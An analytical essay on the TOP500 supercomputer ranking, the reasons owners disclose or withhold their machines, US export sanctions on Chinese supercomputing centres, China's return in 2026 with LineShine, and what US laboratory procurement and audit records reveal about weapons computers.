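Tianhe-2 followed in June 2013, developed by China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution. Kerner gives its speed before a later upgrade as 33.9 petaflop/s, nearly twice that of Oak Ridge's Titan. Two years later the US government barred Intel from supplying chips for the upgrade. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, reached 93.0 petaflop/s, more than five times Titan's 17.6. TOP500 (2018) lists its processor as the Sunway SW26010, a Chinese design. TaihuLight was probably the most informative of the Chinese entries, because it was evidence that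 China could reach the top of the list without American processors.

The dates of American actions in these years don't always fit the idea that they were replies to China. In January 2015, with Tianhe-2 in first place, a House subcommittee held a hearing, published as *Supercomputing and American Technology Leadership* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2015). But the Energy subcommittee had held a hearing on exascale computing on 22 May 2013, before Tianhe-2 appeared on any list, according to insideHPC's *House Hearing on the Exascale Challenge* (2013). Summit, the Oak Ridge machine that took first place from TaihuLight in June 2018, is an even clearer case. The Energy Department had ordered it in 2014, according to eWeek's *U.S. Risks Losing Edge in HPC, Supercomputing, Report Says*, two years before TaihuLight was on the list. Tianhe-2 was already in first place then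 and may have encouraged the order, but the timing is weak evidence of that because the laboratories replace their largest machines every few years anyway.

### Growth, countries and vendors

The list was useful to researchers because of the 499 entries below first place, although newspapers wrote about the top one. KurzweilAI's *TOP500 List of World's Fastest Supercomputers Released* (2002) put the combined LINPACK speed of all 500 systems at 222 teraflop/s in June 2002. Feldman's *China Extends Supercomputer Share on TOP500 List, US Dominates in Total Performance* (2018) reported 1.42 exaflop/s for November 2018, and TOP500 reported 18.74 exaflop/s for June 2026. These figures imply growth of about 70% a year from 2002 to 2018 and 40% a year from 2018 to 2026.

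Part of that slowdown is only apparent, because many Chinese owners later stopped submitting their machines. But growth was already slowing while they were still submitting many. Islam's *China Beats US On Fastest Supercomputers List* gives totals of 672 petaflop/s for November 2016 and 845 for November 2017, an increase of 26%. A single machine can also distort growth figures over short periods. The Earth Simulator accounted for about 40% of the speed added to the list in the first half of 2002, and LineShine for nearly 60% in the first half of 2026.

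Researchers can also calculate shares by country, but which country has the larger share can depend on the measure. The example below uses Feldman's figures for November 2018. Its speeds are approximate because he gives the percentages in whole numbers.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Systems on the list | 227 | 109 |
| Share of systems | 45% | 22% |
| Share of total speed | 31% | 38% |
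| Combined speed (petaflop/s) | 440 | 540 |
| Average speed per system | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Combined speed without each country's two fastest machines | 285 | 300 |

China had twice as many systems on the list as the United States, but China's systems had less total speed. A Xinhua report in China Daily (2018) opened with the number of systems and gave the total speed further down. The following June, China Daily ran the headline "China dominates list of top 500 supercomputers" over an article that put the American share of performance at 38.4% and China's at 29.9%.

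Counting systems is misleading because a machine just above the entry threshold, then 0.87 petaflop/s, counts for as much as Summit. Excluding its two fastest, China's systems averaged about 1.3 petaflop/s. Many entries were also copies of one another, as Jones had found on the previous list. Summing performance can mislead too, because a few machines can supply much of the total. Summit and its sister machine Sierra supplied 44% of the American total, and without each country's two fastest machines, the two totals were about equal.

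In November 2017, China had 35.4% of the list's total computing speed and the United States had 29.6%. Six months later, TOP500 reported that the United States led by 38.2% to 29.1%, mainly because of Summit and Sierra, even though its number of systems had fallen from 145 to 124. The individual machines at the top of the list are a much better guide than these shares to which country can run the largest simulations.

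Vendor shares show a similar split. In November 2002, when the top system was in Japan, American companies had made 91% of the systems on the list, according to a TOP500 release quoted on the context weblog. By November 2018, three Chinese companies, Lenovo, Inspur and Sugon, had built 281 of the 500. But Intel supplied the processors for 95.2% of all systems, so the Chinese companies were mostly building machines around American processors. IBM ranked tenth by number of systems, with only 12, but these included Summit and Sierra, which together had 17% of the list's total speed.

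More recent country shares mostly reflect who takes part in the list. In June 2026 the United States had 162 systems on it, Japan 44, Germany 41 and China 30, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). A single system, LineShine, supplied about 12% of the list's total speed.

### What the list left out

In 2003, House committee staff told members in a footnote to the hearing briefing that the ranking left out classified machines "such as those used by NSA", the National Security Agency, which breaks codes. The budget figures also left out the agency's spending on operating its computers. When members asked whether Japan had the world's fastest computer, the list could therefore show only the fastest one that had been entered.

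The list's broad categories did not show what a machine was used for. A military university developed Tianhe-2, which was housed in a national supercomputing center in Guangzhou, but neither fact establishes whose programs it ran. Outsiders knew what the Earth Simulator was used for because Japan publicized its work and invited foreign scientists to work there.

Other large machines, such as Blue Waters in Illinois, were missing because nobody had run the benchmark on them or nobody had submitted a result. Dongarra said that China had been operating exascale computers for some time without benchmarking them, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*, a summary of a South China Morning Post interview. Outsiders had a general idea of the Chinese machines' designs from scientific papers their users published.

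### Why military owners took part

Owners can easily stay off the list, so it is odd that nuclear weapons laboratories and a military university entered it at all. The best-supported explanation is prestige. Dongarra said in the same interview that a place in the top ten was once "a trophy a country had to boast about", and that Chinese institutions had been enthusiastic about submitting. China's record fits this explanation. It never had more than two systems on the list before November 2001, but it had 227 in November 2018. The attention that comes with a high ranking can also give an owner a reason to stop submitting. Dongarra suggested that a Chinese machine in first place might now prompt the United States to restrict technology exports further. When LineShine appeared in 2026, experts told Reuters that it might be better evidence of Beijing's wish to display self-sufficiency than of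 its position in AI, according to a report in The Express Tribune (2026).

American laboratories tend to play down this motive. Crawford said that Livermore's goal was "not to be No. 1" but to do the calculations its mission required. Yet between June and November 2018 Livermore raised Sierra's LINPACK result from 71.6 to 94.6 petaflop/s, just enough to pass TaihuLight's 93.0 and take second place. Livermore may not have been aiming at TaihuLight, since laboratories also retest new machines as they finish installing and tuning them, but it was willing to use machine time to improve its score.

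Another possible motive is to attract scientists. The Office of Science thought that Japan was using the Earth Simulator to "recruit the best and brightest scientists", a strategy the office said it had invented. American climate researchers were preparing to run their models in Yokohama, but they went for the machine's speed on climate programs and would have gone without a ranking. This motive better explains why a state would build a large computer and open it to visitors than why it would submit a LINPACK score, and it hardly applies to a machine reserved for weapons work.

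The list was most useful to American laboratories seeking funding when another country led it. The Office of Science won its increases while Japan led, and Crawford cited China's success when she argued for exascale funding. Daniel Reed, then director of NCSA, testified to Congress in 2003 and again in 2004 and 2013, and Rick Stevens of Argonne testified in 2004 and 2013. A laboratory that cites a rival's rank needs people to take the ranking seriously, and its own entry helps with that. This is a plausible reason to take part, but although the documents show laboratories using the list to ask for money, none gives this as the reason for submitting.

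A fast computer may also signal a nuclear laboratory's competence. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon underground since 1992, and its laboratories use simulations to judge whether ageing warheads still work. Crawford said these simulations had given the country the confidence to sign a new arms treaty with Russia. A rival who saw Livermore's machines on the list might conclude that the laboratory could maintain its warheads without tests.

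The ranking had little to do with how the laboratories chose their computers. Crawford said that in the early 1990s, when no computer had reached 1 teraflop/s, they worked out that simulating a whole weapon in under a month would need 100. The Earth Simulator led the world in 2002 with a third of that speed, which was still less than they needed. A LINPACK score also does not measure the quality of the weapons simulation software or of the old test data used to check it, and a rival would have to base its judgment on both.

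Like the nuclear laboratories, the NSA has military reasons for owning large computers, but it keeps them off the list. This fits the signalling explanation, since a deterrent works only if rivals believe in it, whereas a codebreaking agency gains nothing by letting its targets know how much computing power it has. Procurement could explain the difference just as well. The nuclear laboratories buy their largest machines through public contracts, so they have little left to hide about the hardware by the time they run LINPACK.

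## China's withdrawal from the list and its return in 2026

China is a better test of voluntary disclosure than the NSA, because its state laboratories took part in the TOP500 for years before they stopped submitting their fastest new machines in about 2019. In June 2026 one center returned with a machine that entered the list in first place. Over the same period the US government restricted exports to a growing number of Chinese supercomputing organizations, so an owner in China had to weigh the prestige of a high rank against the US attention it might attract.

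### Who went on the Entity List, and why

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to send American goods. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add an organisation by majority vote if the committee has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation is acting, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy. Removing one takes a unanimous vote.

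In February 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added the National University of Defense Technology, which had developed Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, to its Entity List, along with the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to the bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), it acted because the university had used American processors and circuit boards in both machines, which the government believed had a role in "nuclear explosive activities". The bureau said it would consider licence applications case by case.

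The next round, in June 2019, was harsher, with licence applications for the new entries now facing a presumption of denial. It covered the large supercomputer manufacturer Sugon, three chip companies connected with it, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), Sugon had "publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses", and the Wuxi institute belonged to a research arm of the Chinese military's General Staff. The bureau named Sugon, the Wuxi institute and the defense university as the three organisations leading China's exascale program, and said the university had been buying goods under another name and at four other addresses.

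In April 2021 the bureau added seven more organisations on the same terms: the national supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers, including Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) is less specific than the earlier notices. It gives one reason for all seven, that they had procured American goods for activities supporting China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its programs for weapons of mass destruction. It does not specify which of these the Shenzhen center had supported. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo calling supercomputing vital for developing "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons and national security systems".

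Publicity contributed to at least one of these decisions, since Sugon's own statements about its military customers were among the bureau's grounds for listing it. The TOP500 had also published that both Tianhe machines used American processors, although the bureau did not cite the ranking. Chinese owners could reasonably conclude that the bureau might cite anything they made public in a future notice. But the US government did not depend on the ranking to find its targets, since it identified the three leaders of the exascale program before any of them had entered an exascale machine.

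### When the submissions stopped

Accounts of when China stopped submitting systems to the list differ by up to six years. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates the halt to 2017. Harold's *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs* (2026) puts the last LINPACK submission in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023. Most of the disagreement disappears if China stopped submitting its leading machines and its ordinary systems at different times.

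The last new Chinese machine to take first place before 2026 was TaihuLight, in June 2016. It stayed there through November 2017, which probably explains the earliest date given for China's withdrawal. The first known decision to hold back a finished machine came in 2019, according to unnamed people quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’*. They said that decision makers had kept Sugon's newest computers, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, off the June 2019 list. They described the computers as more than 50% faster than the best American ones and put the speed at over 200 petaflop/s, but 200 is only 35% more than the 148.6 that Summit had achieved on LINPACK. They may have been comparing a peak speed with a measured one.

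Two exascale machines followed, but neither has ever appeared on the list. Sunway OceanLight was a successor to TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3 came from the defense university. The Next Platform reported in November 2021 that both had exceeded one exaflop/s on LINPACK that March. Either would have led the June 2021 list by a wide margin, since Fugaku held first place with 0.442 exaflop/s.

Chinese owners of ordinary systems kept submitting for longer. In November 2019, five months after the US added Sugon to its Entity List, TOP500 counted 227 Chinese systems, up from 219 in June. The total fell in each later count shown below.

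| Edition | Chinese systems | Average loss per edition since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | |
| June 2022 | 173 | 5% |
| June 2023 | 134 | 12% |
| November 2024 | 63 | 22% |
| June 2025 | 46 | 27% |
| June 2026 | 30 | 19% |
| November 2026 | 18 | 40% |

The 2022 figure comes from the South China Morning Post, and the 2023 figure comes from Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains Top Spot* gives the figures for November 2024 and June 2025 and reports that China introduced no new machines on either list. The June 2026 count comes from the Institute of Physics Belgrade.

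The 27% loss in the first half of 2025 therefore shows how fast Chinese entries disappear when nobody replaces them. Between 2019 and 2022 the count fell by only about 5% per edition, so owners were almost certainly still adding systems. From mid-2023 the count fell at close to the rate expected without replacements. Submissions of ordinary systems probably fell to almost nothing during 2023, which fits the date Reuters gives. That was about four years after the first reported decision to withhold a leading machine.

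By November 2026 China ranked seventh by number of systems, while the United States had 163, according to the state news agency Xinhua (蔺, 2026, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*). Only 27 systems on that list were new, so 27 older ones must have dropped off, at least 12 of them Chinese.

### The evidence for a motive

The usual explanation is that Chinese institutions feared further American sanctions. In 2022 an unnamed Chinese scientist involved in the supercomputing program, who was not authorised to speak to journalists, said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" and blamed "trade frictions", according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. The newspaper also quoted a warning from the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, that companies excelling on the TOP500 "may be blacklisted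 by the US and encounter harsher sanctions". That commentary is the closest to an official explanation. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which supervises supercomputing research, did not respond to the newspaper.

Jack Dongarra has given a similar account for years. According to Tom's Hardware, he has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that Beijing feared tougher action if it showed off its machines, according to Asia Financial's summary of the interview. Dongarra runs the benchmark and knows the people concerned, but his account is secondhand, and nobody has published an order forbidding submissions. In 2022, Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies Chinese industry, warned against jumping to conclusions in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*,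 because some universities were still sending data to international rankings.

These accounts come from several people over several years and agree with one another, so fear of sanctions is probably a large part of the explanation. But the order of events shows that China cannot have been withholding machines in direct response to each sanctions notice. After the 2015 notice, China entered TaihuLight and many smaller machines. In 2019, the decision to withhold the Sugon computers came before the notice that named Sugon. In 2021, the two exascale machines ran LINPACK in March, and the notice followed in April. That month, a contact at a Chinese facility told The Next Platform that he or she was unhappy that the engineers would get no international recognition, and the publication inferred that the decision to keep quiet had come early. Owners seem to have been trying to avoid trouble they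 expected.

The change in licensing policy may help to explain why Chinese organizations had been less cautious in 2015 and 2016. Under case-by-case review, a center on the Entity List could still hope to buy some American parts. A presumption of denial made that very unlikely, so attracting attention could do much more harm by 2019. The bureau still added Sugon to the Entity List, within days of the publication of the ranking from which its computers were missing.

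The Next Platform collected other explanations from heads of high-performance computing at national laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe. One was that China did not want to take first place and then quickly lose it to Frontier, the American exascale machine that observers expected on the November 2021 list. That may have influenced the timing, but it is a weak reason for staying away altogether. Frontier did not appear until June 2022, so a Chinese machine would have led two editions and been the first to reach an exaflop/s on the list.

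Another suggestion was that China withdrew to devalue the ranking, since an American lead means less if the main rival does not take part. The Next Platform itself thought this a bit far-fetched, and it fits badly with the fact that China still had 173 ordinary systems on the list in 2022.

The decline in ordinary systems may also have commercial causes. Manufacturers had submitted many of them to advertise their market share, and doing so became less attractive if a Chinese brand name on the list could cause trouble with American suppliers. China may also have bought fewer machines suited to LINPACK.

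### What outsiders had instead

Scientific papers showed that the missing machines existed and worked. Teams using them competed for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding scientific computing, and had to describe how their programs ran. One 2023 paper reported that the new Sunway machine had 39 million cores, about four times as many as Frontier, according to Asia Financial.

Core count is a poor guide to speed. If the outside estimate of OceanLight's LINPACK speed is right, each of its cores achieves about 27 gigaflop/s, compared with about 159 for each core of the later LineShine. Research teams also choose which programs to report in prize papers, and The Next Platform called the selection cherry-picked. The papers gave China's engineers credit for their work but did not include the standard figures that the TOP500 asks for.

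Outsiders combined the papers with conversations to estimate the machines' speed. Data Center Dynamics gives 1.05 exaflop/s sustained and 1.3 peak for OceanLight, and 1.3 sustained and 1.7 peak for Tianhe-3. In Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*, Dongarra puts at least three Chinese-designed machines between 1.3 and 1.7 exaflop/s and mentions another, with Hygon processors, at 2 exaflop/s. Hygon is an alias of one of the Sugon-linked chip companies that the bureau listed in 2019. Notebookcheck reports a rumour of 2.05 exaflop/s for Tianhe-3. None of these figures is officially confirmed.

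Whether China had the world's fastest supercomputer in 2024 depends partly on whether one compares peak or sustained speed. Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers* quotes Dongarra as saying, "The Chinese have machines that are faster." Frontier, then first on the list, sustained roughly 1.2 exaflop/s on LINPACK. Tianhe-3's estimated 1.3 would have narrowly beaten that, but OceanLight's 1.05 would not. Both machines' estimated peak speeds are below the 2.06 exaflop/s in Frontier's latest entry. Dongarra may well have been right on sustained speed in 2024, but by a margin smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. El Capitan passed both Chinese machines later that year, at 1.742 exaflop/s on LINPACK.

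Woo (2024) reported in *The US-China Supercomputer Rivalry* that secrecy had also made it harder for the US government to tell which country had the faster machines, and that some academics were combing through research papers and cornering Chinese colleagues at conferences.

The Chinese Society of Computer Science still issues an annual list of the country's 100 fastest supercomputers. It publishes their speeds but withholds the exact specifications of the top machines, which Tom's Hardware suggests may be to hide who supplied the hardware. Notebookcheck reports 208 and 125 petaflop/s for the second and third entries, both from 2022. These machines are both faster than TaihuLight, and the second-ranked one would have made the top twenty of the June 2026 TOP500.

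The Chinese list shows that systems of this size exist, but it is incomplete. Its 100 machines totaled 1.398 exaflop/s in 2023 and 1.406 in 2024, about what outsiders attribute to Tianhe-3 alone. A country with an expanding computing industry would hardly have added less than 1% in a year, so the list probably reflects what owners chose to report to the society. Owners evidently still had reasons to be cautious about publishing domestically, perhaps because foreigners read the domestic list too.

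### LineShine

In May 2026 the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen presented an exascale computer with Chinese-designed processors, network and storage. Harold said at the time that the claim needed independent validation. A month later the machine, LineShine, ranked first on the TOP500 with 2.198 exaflop/s, using 13.79 million cores and 42.2 megawatts. It was one of only five publicly verified exascale computers in the world, according to the Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026). LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, collected the award in Hamburg. Lu directs the national centers in Shenzhen and Guangzhou (Shenzhen Government Online, 2026), and the Guangzhou center housed Tianhe-2.

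*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives enough detail for an outsider to check whether the figures are consistent. The machine has 22,680 nodes, each with two 304-core LX2 processors, for a total of 13,789,440 cores, exactly the number on the list. At 120.6 teraflop/s per node, the peak speed is 2.735 exaflop/s, compared with 2.736 on the list. The 45,360 processors would draw about 31 megawatts at their stated 690 watts each, leaving 11 megawatts for the network, the rest of the memory and everything else.

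The benchmark run is plausible too. Meuer and colleagues list a problem of 37,647,359 equations. Solving them requires about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, which would take four and a half hours at the measured speed, three times as long as El Capitan's run. The matrix would occupy 11.3 petabytes of the machine's memory, which Dongarra puts at roughly 13 petabytes. Anyone inventing the entry would have had to make all these values consistent, though the checks do not prove that the run took place as described.

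Dongarra notes that the exact processor model, the manufacturing process and the manufacturer "are not stated". These details would matter most to an American licensing official. Harold attributes the processor to Huawei, and Tom's Hardware considers the Chinese foundry SMIC the obvious candidate to have made it, but nobody has confirmed either. The uses Dongarra describes, including climate forecasting, drug discovery and aircraft aerodynamics, are all scientific or industrial, and they neither confirm nor refute the bureau's 2021 accusation about military work at the center.

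The bureau added the Shenzhen center and six other organisations to the Entity List in April 2021. The center's entry gives "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", the name of the company that built LineShine, as an alias. Hardware work on LineShine began in 2023, so both the host and the builder of the world's top-ranked computer were under a presumption of denial for American goods while the machine was in development.

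Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press quoted an American official on the result. Addison Snell, head of the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters he was not surprised that the machine ranked first, but was surprised that "they submitted it and want recognition for it". Reuters also interviewed Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, who saw the submission as an attempt to persuade the world that export controls were useless, by "hoping we ignore the details". He was probably referring to the machine's lack of advanced AI chips, which Reuters attributes to continuing controls on the tools for making them.

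### Why this machine and no other

LineShine was still first on the next list, in November 2026, and TOP500 noted that "no other big system from China was reported". China's return therefore consisted of one center entering one machine, and any explanation for it needs to apply more to LineShine than to the Chinese systems that were not entered.

Tom's Hardware suggests that because the design was entirely Chinese, Washington had no supplies to cut off afterwards. This is persuasive for LineShine, but OceanLight and Tianhe-3 also had Chinese-designed processors and were not submitted to the list. The difference may lie in manufacturing. The Next Platform observed in 2021 that China lacked the plants to make its most advanced chips, so designers may still have depended on foreign foundries that could obey an American order. If a Chinese plant made LineShine's LX2 processor, that risk had mostly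 gone. The plant could still depend on foreign tools and materials, which would be a good reason not to name it.

The host also had less to lose than most because it had already been on the Entity List for five years. That cannot fully explain the difference, because the defense university and the Tianjin center had been on the Entity List since 2015 and still did not submit Tianhe-3. But Tianhe-3 used processor designs from Phytium, which was not yet on the Entity List when the machine ran LINPACK, so the owners may have been protecting a supplier more than themselves in 2021.

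Funding is another possible difference. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that LineShine had no public funding, which would have made disclosure less politically sensitive, whereas The Next Platform put state spending on the earlier machines in the billions. The claim that LineShine had no public funding is odd for a computer in a national center, and the evidence for it is thin.

Rank may have been the strongest reason for China to return with LineShine. If the outside estimates are right, Tianhe-3 would have placed fourth on the June 2026 list and OceanLight fifth, behind LineShine, El Capitan and Frontier. Neither result would have made headlines. LineShine returned China to the list in first place, on a benchmark that suits processors without AI accelerators, and seemed to show that sanctions had failed.

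These events support the view that owners disclose when it suits them, but almost any behaviour fits that view after the fact. A more specific version, that owners publish whatever flatters them, can be tested, and it fails in two cases. China did not announce its two exascale machines in 2021, and the Shenzhen center submitted a result for HPL-MxP, a test on which LineShine did worse, coming fourth.

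It fits the record better to say only that owners submit a machine when the prestige outweighs the risk to its suppliers. That would account for the many ordinary entries before 2019, the absence of OceanLight and Tianhe-3, and a 2026 entry that gives the number of cores but not the chip's maker. The 2 exaflop/s machine that Dongarra mentioned would be the best test. If it exists and reaches that speed on LINPACK, it could have beaten El Capitan and led the list before LineShine did, but its owner has not entered it. Its processors come from a company on the Entity List and use the x86 design, which originated at Intel.

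## What national-laboratory purchases made public

The price, site, builder and purpose of El Capitan were public in August 2019, more than five years before the machine entered the TOP500. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wanted it for nuclear weapons work, and the simulations it runs are mostly secret. But the laboratory belongs to the US Department of Energy, which buys its largest computers with money approved by Congress and cannot easily keep those purchases secret.

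A public buyer discloses facts about a computer because manufacturers, Congress and auditors need them. Manufacturers need to know how fast the machine must be and how much electricity it may use before they can bid. Congress wants to know why the machine is needed before it funds the purchase. Afterwards, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO, since 2004 the Government Accountability Office) can ask what the money bought. These disclosures don't depend on a LINPACK run, so they leave a record of the machine even if its owner never submits it to a ranking.

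### Stating the need

The practice of buying the fastest weapons computers in public view took shape in the mid-1990s under the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which was meant to replace underground nuclear tests with simulations. ASCI relied on commercial computer manufacturers, so it had to tell them what it wanted. The program also mattered abroad, since GAO considered it a major factor in American support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. A secret program would have given other governments little reason to believe that the United States could manage without tests.

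A purchase starts with a statement of what the buyer needs the machine for. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999) explains ASCI's reasoning in some detail. Certain two-dimensional weapons calculations had taken up to 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer from the years when part of the existing stockpile was designed. Moving to three dimensions makes such a calculation 1,000 times larger, and modeling the physics in more detail could multiply its size by another 100,000. The department concluded from estimates like these that it needed 100 teraflop/s, about 10,000 times the speed of the original designers' machines. It expected better software to provide another factor of ten.

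An outsider could check that target. A 100,000-fold gain would cut the three-dimensional calculation to about five hours, but with all the extra physics it would still take around 57 years. The 100 teraflop/s machine could therefore only be a first step, and the laboratories were bound to ask for much faster ones. El Capitan's LINPACK speed is about 18,000 times that target, so by the same rough arithmetic it could do the calculation with all the extra physics in a little over a day.

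### Request and contract

Livermore bought El Capitan together with two civilian laboratories, Oak Ridge and Argonne, in an arrangement called CORAL. The Department of Energy's *CORAL Update for ASCAC* (2014) explains that buying jointly would leave manufacturers with fewer requests to answer and let the laboratories pool their research money and expertise. In February 2018, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2018) announced in a federal purchasing bulletin that the three were preparing a single request for proposals, covering computers for 2021 to 2023 and the engineering work needed to develop them.

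The request came out on 9 April. Feldman (2018), in *DOE Shifts Exascale Plans into High Gear*, put its value at up to $1.8 billion for at least two exascale machines. According to insideHPC's *DOE Issues RFP for Exascale Supercomputers* (2018), each had to reach at least 1.3 exaflop/s, could draw up to 40 megawatts and would probably cost $400 to $600 million. Because the laboratories shared one request, the published minimum speed was the same for the weapons machine as for Oak Ridge's civilian one.

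The award followed in August 2019. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019), Cray would deliver El Capitan in late 2022, with a sustained speed of more than 1.5 exaflop/s. The announcement stated that the machine was for maintaining the nuclear stockpile and that designers at all three weapons laboratories would use it. The Exascale Computing Project's *From HPCwire* adds that full production would begin in late 2023. Seven months after the award, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had since bought Cray, raised the planned speed to 2 exaflop/s and named AMD as its partner (HPE, 2020).

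| Date | Step | What an outsider learned | Time before El Capitan entered the TOP500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Notice of a coming request | Three laboratories would buy together, for 2021 to 2023 | 6 years 9 months |
| April 2018 | Request for proposals | At least 1.3 exaflop/s, up to 40 megawatts, $400 to $600 million | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2019 | Contract | Cray, $600 million, over 1.5 exaflop/s, delivery in late 2022 | 5 years 3 months |
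| March 2020 | Manufacturer's announcement | AMD, 2 exaflop/s | 4 years 8 months |
| November 2024 | First TOP500 entry | 1.742 exaflop/s on LINPACK | |

These figures were a good guide to the finished machine. El Capitan drew 29.7 megawatts on LINPACK, well under the limit, and its first result beat the contract's 1.5 exaflop/s. It passes the later target of 2 exaflop/s on peak speed but not on LINPACK, so whether it met that target depends on which speed HPE meant. The dates were less reliable, as El Capitan entered the ranking about a year after the planned start of full production.

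Like Livermore, Los Alamos National Laboratory published the price of a weapons computer. It announced a $105 million contract for Crossroads, which scientists from all three laboratories would share.

### The budget

Congress sees spending on a weapons computer mainly as part of a larger program's budget. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) has a single line for this work in its Livermore table, "Advanced Simulation and Computing", with $297 million for fiscal 2025, $238 million for 2026 and $233 million for 2027. El Capitan's contract was worth at least two years of that line. The drop of a fifth after 2025 might mean that the largest payments for the machine had ended, but the table does not confirm this. The department also notes that these tables leave out the use of balances from earlier years, so money a laboratory had saved for a computer would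 not show.

Older figures suggest that a program's total budget can greatly exceed its spending on new machines. GAO broke down the $516 million that ASCI requested for fiscal 1999, and only $70 million of it, about a seventh, was for computers. Another $152 million was for software, and $156 million was for running existing computing facilities and related work.

### Acceptance tests and audits

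The buyer tests a new machine against the contract before accepting it, but the public often learns little more than the date of acceptance. The 2014 CORAL slides, for example, list acceptance dates of December 2012 for Argonne's 10-petaflop/s machine and May 2013 for Oak Ridge's 27-petaflop/s Titan. Such a date shows that the machine exists and satisfied an expert customer, but not what it had to do to pass.

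GAO's 1999 report went further because its auditors could compare the department's claims with the contract. The department had announced that a new ASCI computer at Los Alamos held the world record for sustained speed. GAO found that the test behind the record was "substantially easier" than the one in the contract, on which the machine would have run at half the announced speed. Reliability problems had also kept the computer from passing all its acceptance tests on time. Outsiders would probably not have learned this from the press release or from a ranking.

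The auditors also found how much the laboratories used their machines, which no other document in the sequence covers. Nextgov's *GAO* (1998) reported that the department's 42 supercomputers ran at an average of 59% of capacity while it planned to buy five more within two years. According to GAO's *DOE’s Oversight of Supercomputers*, most supercomputers could generate usage data automatically, but neither the laboratories nor the department systematically kept this data. GAO's *Department of Energy* reported that the department spent about $826 million buying and running supercomputers between 1994 and 1997.

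In 1999 GAO reported on ASCI's costs and software. The estimated cost for fiscal 1996 to 2001 had risen from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion in four years, and the department did not track costs by project. Officials at Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a major software project was six months late, although its paperwork listed most milestones as met. Half of Sandia's software projects were behind schedule or delayed by changes to funding or plans. Such delays matter when judging a country's computing power because a fast machine is of limited use to a weapons laboratory without the programs to run on it.

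The department promised better planning but rejected GAO's advice to track costs by project and to put the program under the department's highest level of oversight, which it thought would duplicate existing reviews. Audits are a powerful but irregular check, and GAO did each of these two because a committee chairman had requested it. GAO did not verify the department's financial data itself, because it had already approved the accounts that included them.

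### Gaps in the record

Other public buyers do not follow this sequence. An outsider who added up the Energy Department's purchases would still have missed the National Security Agency's computers.

The public $600 million contract figure for El Capitan does not separate hardware from development work or show any discount. A manufacturer may sell the world's fastest computer cheaply for the publicity, so another buyer might have to pay more than the roughly $340 million per exaflop/s that the El Capitan figures imply.

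A request for proposals may also include machines that nobody orders. According to The Next Platform's *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals*, the 2018 request allowed for a third computer, at Argonne, if the Department of Energy could find another $400 to $600 million. When the department announced El Capitan 16 months later, it counted only three exascale machines, and the only one at Argonne was Aurora, which it had ordered earlier. Anyone who took the $1.8 billion in the headline as settled spending would have expected a fourth.

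Plans can change greatly after an order, and Aurora is the clearest case. In 2014 the department expected all three machines from the first CORAL purchase in 2017 or 2018. Summit and Sierra arrived in 2018, but by then Aurora's date had moved to 2021, and Data Center Dynamics' *US plans to spend up to $1.8bn on two new exascale supercomputers* described it as the country's first exascale computer. Oak Ridge's Frontier, from the later request, was instead the first to reach an exaflop/s, in 2022. The successive documents made Aurora's delay visible, but anyone who relied on the original plan would have credited Argonne with a new machine years too early.

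### A European purchase

The European Union buys supercomputers jointly with its member states through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. On 31 August 2026, news outlets reported its contract for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer planned for the CSC computing center in Kajaani, Finland. *AMD to power Europe's next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the manufacturer, Bull, will use AMD's MI430X chips and 256-core processors. *LUMI AI Factory* (Rißka) gives the price as €387.8 million and the planned start as 2027. *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was Bull's first major deal since the French government renationalised it.

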